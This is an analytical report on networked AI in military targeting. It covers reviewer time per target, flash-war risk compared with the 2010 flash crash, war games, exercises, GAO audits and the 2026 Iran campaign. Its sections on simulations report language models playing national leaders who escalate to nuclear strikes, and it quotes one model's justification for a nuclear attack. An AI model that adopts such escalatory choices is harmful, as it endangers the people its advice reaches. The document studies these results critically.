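Suppose 20 people, the number in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours without rest. They would have 28,800 minutes between them, or 28.8 minutes of one person's time per target. Checking each target for an hour would take 1,000 hours of work, which would require about 42 people working all 24 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

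This is only an illustration. The figure of 1,000 comes from the first day of the war with Iran and the figure of 20 from exercises, and there is no evidence that 20 people reviewed all the targets in Iran. Militaries also prepare many targets long beforehand. Analysts can study an air base for weeks, so on the day of the strike they may only need to check that nothing has changed. If 800 of the 1,000 targets needed ten minutes each, the same 20 people would have 104 minutes for each of the other 200. But an old file may contain an outdated fact, as one reportedly did at Minab, and ten minutes may not be enough to find it.

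Other assumptions make the time shorter. If the 20 people worked in two 12-hour shifts, the average would fall to 14.4 minutes. If they also rejected two proposals for every one they approved, they would have to examine 3,000, which leaves 4.8 minutes each. A careful reviewer spends time on rejected proposals too, and a count of targets struck leaves those out.

### Whether good interfaces leave more time for judgement

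Supporters of these systems can reply that people used to waste most of their time. Drew Cukor recalled that analysts spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis. If software raised that share to 50 per cent, each analyst would have almost 17 times as much time for it. The OFFSET results partly support this argument. Both commanders said that selecting vehicles by hand affected their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said that they could not turn to higher-level tasks when automatic selection was unreliable.

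Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, expect the human role to move from control to command as robots become more autonomous. They compare it to *mission command*, in which a leader sets the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risks but lets subordinates choose the method. The model is attractive, but they support it with an argument and an invented scenario rather than an experiment. Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand the purpose. A lieutenant who is ordered to attack a convoy but finds a wedding party will probably check the order before attacking, whereas a robot will do so only if its designers anticipated that kind of situation.

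Software can also direct a person's attention. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained a program on people's choices of which robot to control when they had only a few, then used it to choose for them when they had more. In a study with twelve participants, the program helped with a simulated navigation task. However, if an operator tends to ignore a certain kind of problem, such a program may learn to ignore it too.

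A military can use the time that software saves for judgement or for more strikes. If analysts had 17 times as long to think but 10 times as many targets, each target would get only about 1.7 times as much thought as before. With 20 times as many targets, each would get less than before. Cuts in staff would reduce it further. According to The War Zone, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind DASH, was enthusiastic about being able to carry out several kill chains at once. His enthusiasm suggests that the Air Force would use at least some of the time for more strikes.

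Interface design can help people exercise judgement when they review a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best remedies for automation bias get users to question the output and verify it independently. A targeting screen could hide the machine's label until the analyst had entered her own. This would slow every review, so a commander might reserve it for targets near homes or schools. Trainers could also measure how carefully people check by mixing a few false targets into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

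## War games and the comparison with automated markets

A reviewer has little time even when only her own side has automated forces. If both sides have them, their machines react to each other, and a small clash could grow into a battle before any officer works out how it began. Writers on military AI call this a *flash war*, after the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Nobody has observed a flash war, so the argument relies mostly on failures in automated markets. Researchers have also looked for evidence in war games.

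### Two failures in automated markets

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. That afternoon, in an already unsettled market, a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

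At 2.45 p.m. the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, because trading firms' programs had paused and left few buyers. Some shares sold for a cent. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own system, not an interaction with rival programs. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the day's orders set off an old program still on that server. The old program no longer received a count of the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled, and it turned 212 customer orders into four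 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff had time to intervene but not to find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers fail in the same way.

### From a false alarm to a battle

Suppose two navies, Blue and Red, keep drones and automated defences around a disputed reef. Blue's software misclassifies a turn by a Red drone as the start of an attack and jams its radio link, as Blue's rules allow. Red's rules treat jamming as a sign of attack, so Red's software fires on the jammer. Blue's sensors now report a real attack, and the original mistake no longer matters. Blue's network alerts nearby ships and batteries, which join in. Officers on both sides see an enemy attack on their screens, and whichever side stops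 its machines first leaves its crews exposed. The two forces have become tightly coupled, although neither navy can inspect the other's software.

How far the violence escalates depends on how strongly each side's machines reply. Suppose Blue's machines reply with 90 per cent of the force they have just received, and Red's with 130 per cent. Each full exchange then multiplies the violence by 1.17 (0.9 × 1.3). If an exchange takes 20 seconds and officers need five minutes to step in, there is time for 15 exchanges, and the violence grows more than tenfold. If Red's figure were also 90 per cent, the violence would shrink to about 4 per cent of its starting level in the same time. Speed therefore determines how far escalation can go before people step in, but does not cause it on its own. Even if Blue tests its own rules and finds them restrained, the outcome also depends on Red's rules, which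 are secret.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, and the exchanges later cancelled trades under rules their members had accepted. A military officer can halt only her own side's machines, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Governments could negotiate common rules, but they would still have no authority above them that could impose a pause during a clash.

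Pausing also has different effects in markets and in combat. In 2010, firms that stopped trading made the crash worse, because prices collapse when there are no buyers. In a clash, a side that stops firing gives the enemy's machines less to react to, although it may lose whatever those machines are already aiming at.

Physical forces are also slow. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes ten minutes to cover 150 km, and a warship may need a day to reach the fight. Launchers run out of missiles, whereas Knight's servers could go on sending orders. A flash war is therefore most plausible where opposing weapons are already within range of each other, or where the attack needs no travel time, as with jamming and cyberattacks. Even then, the machines might produce only a short, violent incident. To turn it into a war, governments would have to send larger forces, and they would usually have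 hours or days to decide.

Officials may also refuse to field the riskiest combinations. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects that senior US policymakers would probably limit autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI is opaque. This seems reasonable for a blockade, which leaves time for caution, but commanders expecting hundreds of missiles at once would have a stronger reason to automate.

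### Games about automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the US research institute RAND, tested the idea in a war game. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signalled resolve by varying how much autonomy they gave their systems. This resembles throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, but a rival can't see a software setting the way a driver can see a missing wheel.

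The study concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. According to an article about the game from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, humans will have to deter machines, and machines will deter humans and each other. A machine can be deterred only if someone has written the harms of fighting into its rules.

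RAND calls its report exploratory. One game can show that players find a route to escalation plausible, but not how often real forces would take it. Its designers or umpires also decide how the machines behave. The same limit applies to games about combat. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added remotely operated and autonomous vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics. Players can learn a lot about tactics this way, but how well the vehicles fight depends heavily on the statistics the researchers chose.

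The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed safety measures for uncrewed craft to prevent incidents that could inflame relations between the United States and China. It had run a tabletop game on the subject with the Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. The reef example shows why this could work. If Blue cut its reply from 90 to 70 per cent, the violence would shrink slightly with each exchange (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91), even if Red changed nothing. However, Blue would have to accept weaker defences and guess Red's figure.

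### An experiment with 29 officials

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2023) argued that claims about flash wars rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and reported a controlled experiment instead. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of a fictional state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and gave only one group an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. Both groups faced the same script, in which the rival's moves escalated from a crisis to strikes on early-warning radars and bomber bases.

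In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

The experiment can't support so broad a claim. If the groups were about equal, each had around 15 people, too few to reliably detect anything but a huge difference, such as 50 per cent of one group choosing a response against 95 per cent of the other. The experiment also varied what players knew about a rival's AI, whereas the flash-war argument concerns how fast machines react to each other, and a scripted rival doesn't react at all. The players' discussions suggest that this knowledge mattered somewhat, because players without it worried more about the rival's systems and sought more diplomatic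 contact. Players who had it feared that automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for deliberate escalation.

CSIS answers this fear with a theoretical argument that a program trained on past data should treat extra flights as routine, because wars are rare. But rarity also makes most alarms false, as in the earlier detector example, and a military that is afraid of missing an attack will set its detector to raise more alarms. A flash war also doesn't require any program to predict war, since Blue's software in the reef example only had to misread a turn.

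### Eight nations and one language model

Games in which language models play national leaders record the policies that the models tend to choose, so they are relevant to governments that might ask a model for advice in a crisis. They provide no evidence about flash war, a different danger, because they contain no sensors or weapons that react within seconds.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early simulation, which used models from 2023. Eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones, interacted for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight nations. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models in the prompt that their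 actions would have real consequences. A second model summarised each day's results for use the next day. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack).

Each action has a severity score, ranging from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. The table gives averages for the neutral start and counts actions across all eight nations.

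| Model | Escalation score | Violent actions per run | Nuclear strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Yet it scored lower than GPT-3.5, which launched far fewer nuclear strikes. GPT-4 committed no violent acts but scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat. The score adds up every action, so many small provocations can outweigh a few attacks. Counts of violent actions are therefore a better guide to danger.

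All five models escalated at the start, and in some runs escalation rose by more than half in a single day. Most of the increases between the start and the end of the simulation were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral runs. This is a rise of 156 per cent, though the paper gives it as 256 per cent.

Rivera and colleagues also reran the neutral scenario with seven changes to the set-up, such as banning messages or telling the models it was only a simulation. None of the changes significantly affected the average score of the three models tested, though ten runs per version could easily miss a moderate effect. Removing the nations' goals did significantly reduce severe actions by GPT-3.5.

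### Making the models calmer

Users may be able to reduce escalation without retraining a model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. They varied its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, and added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

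Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Asking the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28 per cent, and a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 per cent. The wording of a prompt can therefore make a large difference, although the earlier changes to the set-up had no clear effect on the score. Tension still rose during the game under the two changes that lowered the score most, but more slowly.

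Elbaum and Panter say calls to restrict such models are premature. They regard Mistral as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the others. But even before any treatment, its score was below those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original study. The treatments were also applied to all eight nations, whereas a government can restrain only its own AI adviser. The study did not test how a restrained nation would fare among aggressive ones or measure whether the nations achieved their aims.

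### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers inspired by the Cold War. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

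In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have given a misleading picture of how the model behaves. But the deadline games also had more alarming plots, involving fear of a first strike and regime survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

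An accident rule added some of the uncertainty of war to the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a harsher one, and only the side responsible learned that this was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, while in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. These accidents are the closest the simulations come to the false alarm at the reef, because the opponent could not distinguish a mistake from a deliberate attack.

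No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The rules may explain this result, which Payne finds puzzling. The side with the harsher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A concession therefore usually loses territory, and if both leaders back down equally, neither gains any. The success of aggressive players is thus partly a result of the rules. The briefings also encouraged drama by describing one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Each model played both leaders, which makes the differences between models more convincing than the overall rate of nuclear use. Payne varied the plots but not the wording of the instructions, and left the effect of prompting to later work.

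### Whether the models or the rules escalate

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory obtained a very different result. They placed two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis and let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that state had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

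League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals may explain more than the models' own tendencies. Other writers blame training texts, which contain far more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell these explanations apart. GPT-3.5 took fewer severe actions when it had no goals, which gives their idea some support, but this is a single result from an old model. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying the goals and the freedom of movement separately, because more runs of the same game would measure a model's bias precisely but wouldn't show its cause.

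If goals are the main cause, this is only partly reassuring. Governments have goals in a crisis, and an official who asks a model for options will probably state them. The practical remedy would be for the official to state limits as well, such as the risks the government will not accept.

### Games and real governments

Neither kind of game reproduces how a government makes decisions. A president hears from generals, diplomats and allies who disagree, and can often wait a day or call the other side. Human players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games push players towards action more than reality does. A language model playing a president makes the final choice, whereas an adviser can only influence that choice. Nobody can check the results against a real nuclear war between great powers, because none has occurred.

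To study the effect of a model's advice, researchers would need games in which some officials receive its recommendations and others don't. The experiments with West Point cadets made this kind of comparison, but for a decision that took seconds and had a known right answer. A test of the flash-war argument would need two human teams, each with automated forces and a command to stop them. The teams would play the same clash with machines that react within ten seconds in some games and ten minutes in others. If the fast games escalated no further than the slow ones before the teams stopped their forces, the argument would be much weaker.

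## Exercises, field trials and government audits

Field exercises replace some of the assumptions of a war game with real soldiers, radios and guns. Officers who have taken part in American exercises with networked AI usually report that decisions became many times faster. In related programmes, government auditors and testers have found unclear goals, security weaknesses and trials that left out some of the hardest conditions. These findings don't necessarily contradict the officers' reports, because the officers mostly describe how fast a task went, while the auditors ask whether anyone has shown that the whole system works.

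### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps and a group of software companies developed MSS. Soldiers practised finding, choosing and attacking targets, first in basic simulations and later by firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles and quickly learned from regular exercises whether their changes helped.

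The comparison between the corps's 20 people and the 2003 Iraq war's cell of more than 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco and her colleagues interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. She compares the two cells' staff numbers and "performance", but doesn't define performance. She was studying how the corps developed the software, and considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two cells handled the same number of targets, how long they spent on each or how many of their choices were wrong.

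Even the staff numbers may not be comparable. Probasco counts 20 people in the corps's cell, but says the older cell "benefitted" from 2,000 staff, who could include people working elsewhere. Counting the corps's cell the same way would mean adding some of the people who kept MSS running, and at least 21 companies took part in its development. The saving in labour is probably large, but a hundredfold saving is hard to believe without a list of who was counted.

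*Defense Command and Control*, the April 2025 report on CJADC2 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says the corps's targeting team processed 55 targets a day during a contingency operation. Officials thought that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. Army leaders also told Probasco's team they hoped units could make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

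### Three minutes in Morocco

African Lion 2026 was a US-led exercise with 30 partner nations. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that staff in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, used Palantir's software to make a decision in three minutes that "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. That would make it 40 to 60 times as fast.

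The three minutes may well be accurate, but the two or three hours are one officer's estimate of how long the old method would have taken. Nobody appears to have given the same problem to a second team with older tools. In this drill, a person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire, so the process became faster without removing human approval. Leonguerrero did not say how much of the three minutes the approver had, or what information they could check.

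The exercise also tested Overland AI's ULTRA, a ground vehicle that drives itself to a chosen place while a remote operator controls its machine gun. First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri, who leads an Army innovation team, estimated that two robots replaced about 40 people in one drill. This clearly benefits the soldiers who would otherwise have led the assault, but as with Scarlet Dragon, a full count of labour would include operators, mechanics and the company's staff.

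A better-designed comparison took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2025. The weapons company Anduril reported that soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions with its software alongside crews who used the older method. It wrote that the team using the older method struggled with delays while the team using its software fired "in seconds". Both teams worked on the same ranges, which rules out many other explanations for the difference. But Anduril was describing its own product, and the result covers only the last part of the kill chain, after someone has chosen the target.

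### The audit of CJADC2

GAO spent more than two years auditing CJADC2 and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. It found that the Pentagon still lacked a guiding framework, even though a Pentagon team had produced seven sets of strategies, plans and technical guides since 2020. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the effort.

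The goal had also shifted. The Pentagon first promoted CJADC2 as connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that this idea was now widely considered unrealistic. Later briefings described CJADC2 as having no single end state and no fixed benchmarks for cost, schedule or performance. Without these, it is hard to show that the effort has failed, or that the $1.4 billion the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2025 has brought it closer to its goal.

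The commands and services built data-sharing systems largely in isolation, which may waste money and can keep good methods from spreading. Officials from the 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that other units would struggle to copy their approach because nobody had written formal guidelines for it. Even if the Scarlet Dragon result is accurate, another corps that buys the same software may not match it.

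GAO examined how the Pentagon managed the effort, not whether linked systems hit the right targets. Its report also includes successes. US Central Command said that tools from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. Local gains like this can occur even when overall coordination is poor, and they don't show where the whole effort is heading, which is what the auditors asked.

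The Pentagon accepted two of the three recommendations and part of the other. By then it had listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, and service officials welcomed the list. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a study of where to put MSS, with a possible CJADC2 programme office as one option. A single office could settle disputes over priorities, but it would still need metrics.

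Replicator, a Pentagon drone programme announced in August 2023, had the opposite problem, because its goal was easy to count but narrow. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that officials wanted to field several thousand cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. A delivery count can show whether factories and buyers kept up, but not whether the vehicles can share targets or divide up a search, because drones that each need their own pilot count the same as drones that cooperate.

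### An early prototype and its security

The Army's main project in this area is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines radios, computers, a common store of data and more than 40 applications. Its trials have received more outside scrutiny than most. The 4th Infantry Division has tested a version from an Anduril-led team that includes Palantir and Microsoft, and the 25th has tested one from Lockheed Martin.

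On 5 September 2025 an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, warned in an internal memorandum that the Army should treat the Anduril team's prototype as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The prototype also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably gain lasting access unnoticed.

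This endangers the whole network, since a weakness in one application can expose data from all the others. Probasco notes that MSS can already limit what users see by role and clearance, which showed that the access problem was solvable.

Anduril called the memorandum an outdated snapshot and said it had already fixed the problems as part of normal development. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the weaknesses. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which doesn't address the complaints about other companies' applications. Anduril's defence is partly reasonable, because reviewers should find flaws in a prototype that is a few months old, and they found these before any soldier depended on it in a war. But the company's statement that it has fixed the flaws is weaker evidence than a new test would be.

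Some of that evidence has since appeared in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), in which officials said that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before use. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically while investigators looked for the cause. These measures directly address the complaint about unchecked software, but the officials did not say whether the system now limits and records each user's access. In combat, a false alarm could also trigger automatic isolation and take away an application when a unit needs it.

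### The trials of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives in the Ivy Sting 3 exercise, according to The Washington Times (2025). Clearing a strike, which includes checking that the airspace is free and that no friendly soldiers are in the way, had previously taken up to 20 minutes, but an officer said it now took seconds. However, the new artillery software could not calculate all the firing missions, and the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that this part of the code was not due until January. The score of 11 out of 13 also counts every objective equally, although being unable to fire some missions may matter more to a unit than its other successes.

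The Army's own testers examined another exercise in early 2026. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that they found the radio and satellite links resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". The testers left closer study of disrupted networks and the system's vulnerabilities to later events.

The division faced real jamming and cyberattacks in May at an exercise called Ivy Mass, which involved a dozen powerful jammers and 11 cyber teams, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). Some soldiers mistook the interference for an ordinary equipment fault and spent their time on repairs. A laboratory test of the radios would not have revealed this problem, because it depended on what soldiers believed was wrong with them. The Army expects new algorithms to help soldiers distinguish jamming from a fault, but Ellis said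 that tactics would have to change too.

About 10,000 soldiers from the division then went to the Mojave Desert in July for Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise against a human opposing force. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), whose reporter spent four days there, troops found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. They also had fairly frequent connection problems, applications that didn't show all the data they needed, and hardware that overheated. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their tablets, according to Axios.

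On 29 July, the day the exercise ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to expand to more units. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized", and the Army said NGC2 had shortened the kill chain but gave no figures. More than 100 assessors had collected data during the exercise, and they are unlikely to have finished analysing it before the announcement. The Army had already chosen Anduril's data layer as its common standard in June, before the exercise began.

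Army Secretary Dan Driscoll defended the pace, saying that moving too slowly was the greater danger to the country. His argument has some merit, because soldiers would otherwise keep older systems that have their own faults, and early use reveals problems. The Army also plans to start with a corps headquarters and may drop parts that performed badly. Introducing software at a headquarters is safer than starting with radios and computers for troops under fire.

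In August GAO approved of how the Army changes the design in response to soldiers' comments, but found that the Army had no detailed schedule beyond 2027 and no estimate of the total cost. The Army tentatively hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to produce a schedule and a cost estimate.

### Why speed is easier to measure than errors

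An exercise can measure speed with little more than two timestamps from a computer log, but somebody has to define the start and the end. Osborn (2026), writing about NGC2 for a military news site, gives the time from sensor to shooter as milliseconds in one passage and seconds in another. A computer may pass on a message in milliseconds, but no officer can approve a strike that quickly.

Errors are harder to measure because someone has to know what each object was. In an exercise, unlike in war, the organisers can record the position of every vehicle and later compare it with the map on the screen. Yet none of the officers who reported faster decisions also gave an error rate. An exercise in an empty desert will also make a detector's alerts look more reliable than they would near a town, because most vehicles in the desert belong to one of the two forces, so the base rate of real targets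 is high.

Finding rare errors also takes a very large number of cases. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Even if all 26 of Anduril's howitzer missions had been perfect, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. To show that it was below one in a thousand, a team would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, which would take almost eight weeks at 55 targets a day. The 18th Airborne Corps once made 62 software updates in ten months, and at that rate the software would change about 11 times during the test.

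Results under jamming depend on how skilled the opponent is. The officer who led the opposing force at Ivy Mass said his soldiers had only moderately more experience of electronic warfare than the division they were jamming, so a practised enemy might do more damage. American rules prevented the organisers from jamming GPS, so they used devices that imitated the effect. In July a simulation team added computer-generated units to load the network with realistic traffic, but the team was still working on more complex simulations of disrupted links, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026).

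Harm to civilians is the hardest to measure because nobody lives on a firing range. An exercise can test whether staff notice a school marked on the map, but it is less likely to test what happens when the school is missing from the map, unless the organisers remove it on purpose. They could also use actors and furnished buildings to count how often a team would have hit people it had failed to notice. Such a count would be artificial, but better than treating the absence of real casualties as a good result.

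### What a test of the whole network would need

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also reviewed a group of linked systems for cyber operations and found too little data for even a preliminary judgement of how well the whole worked. It called for regular tests, the facilities to run them and requirements for the combined system as well as its parts. For a targeting network, such a requirement might specify a maximum number of wrong targets per thousand, with and without jamming. Testers would have to set the limit before the trial, because otherwise they could be tempted to accept whatever result the system achieved.

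The trial should cover everything from the first detection to the check after the strike, and run for several days, long enough to tire the staff. A blind comparison with teams that use older tools, like the one suggested for the Air Force's planning software, would settle most of the doubts about Scarlet Dragon. The organisers would have to count everyone who supported each team, including contractors, and check each choice against the recorded facts.

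In a test, harmless objects should greatly outnumber targets, and some of them should be decoys. The testers would record every case where two checks failed on the same object. They would also plant faults, such as a ten-minute-old position, a wrong label or an outdated entry for a school, and measure how far each one spread through the system before somebody stopped it. With drones or uncrewed boats from different makers, they would instead stop one without warning and see whether the others avoid it.

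The opposing force should be free to choose when and how to interfere, without telling the staff. The testers would record how long the staff took to notice the interference, what they approved in the meantime and whether they could continue with paper maps and voice radio. The most useful result might be the number of strikes a team approved based on outdated information.

Simulation can replace some of the live trials that no army can afford. But the simulation team in the Mojave told Borgeson that adding models takes time because they can interact in unwanted ways. Testers would therefore have to check a sample of the simulated results against live trials.

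People who don't build, buy or command the system should run the test and report failures as well as successes. They would also have to repeat part of it after major updates, perhaps with a fixed set of several thousand recorded cases that the developers never see. This would be slow and expensive, but a $50 million trial would add at most 5 per cent to the cost of equipping the 4th Infantry Division with NGC2, which Army officials put at more than $1 billion. Ten more divisions are due to receive the system.

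## Observation of use in war: Iran, Ukraine and Gaza

The best-documented cases of networked AI in combat are the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, Ukraine's defence against Russia, and Israel's campaign in Gaza from October 2023.

### The count of targets in Iran

The campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals, so the pace can be calculated. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, gave the table's 24-hour figure in a briefing reported in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026). The 72-hour figure comes from *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026), the 11 March figure from DefenseScoop, and the last two from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

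| Point in the campaign | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | more than 1,700 | 350 |
| 11 March | more than 5,500 | about 475 |
| 28 March | more than 11,000 | about 320 |
| 6 April | more than 13,000 | about 220 |

The totals are rounded, so the daily averages are rough. They agree fairly well with a CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

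The count also depends on what is considered a target. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* explains that the total includes individual launchers, radars and bunkers as well as whole installations, so one base can count as a dozen targets. The number of strikes can also differ from the number of targets. An Israeli official counted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up less than 40 per cent of the 13,000 targets in the American count.

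The most quoted figure after the first day's is 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Terrill reports in Military Times that officials say they used MSS "to identify and bomb" more than 2,000 targets. CENTCOM said at the time that its forces had hit close to 2,000 targets in roughly the first 100 hours. The numbers are nearly the same, but CENTCOM was counting everything its forces hit, while the officials credit MSS with helping to identify all of those targets. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a smaller figure from unnamed sources, who told the Washington Post that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested "hundreds of targets", supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

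### What else set the pace

Caine's briefing explains much of the first day without mentioning AI. He said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. In the 30 days before the attack, the United States moved hundreds of fighters, tanker aircraft and two carrier groups into position. American cyber and space units first disrupted Iran's communications. More than 100 aircraft then arrived in a single wave, and missiles fired from a distance hit hundreds of preplanned targets.

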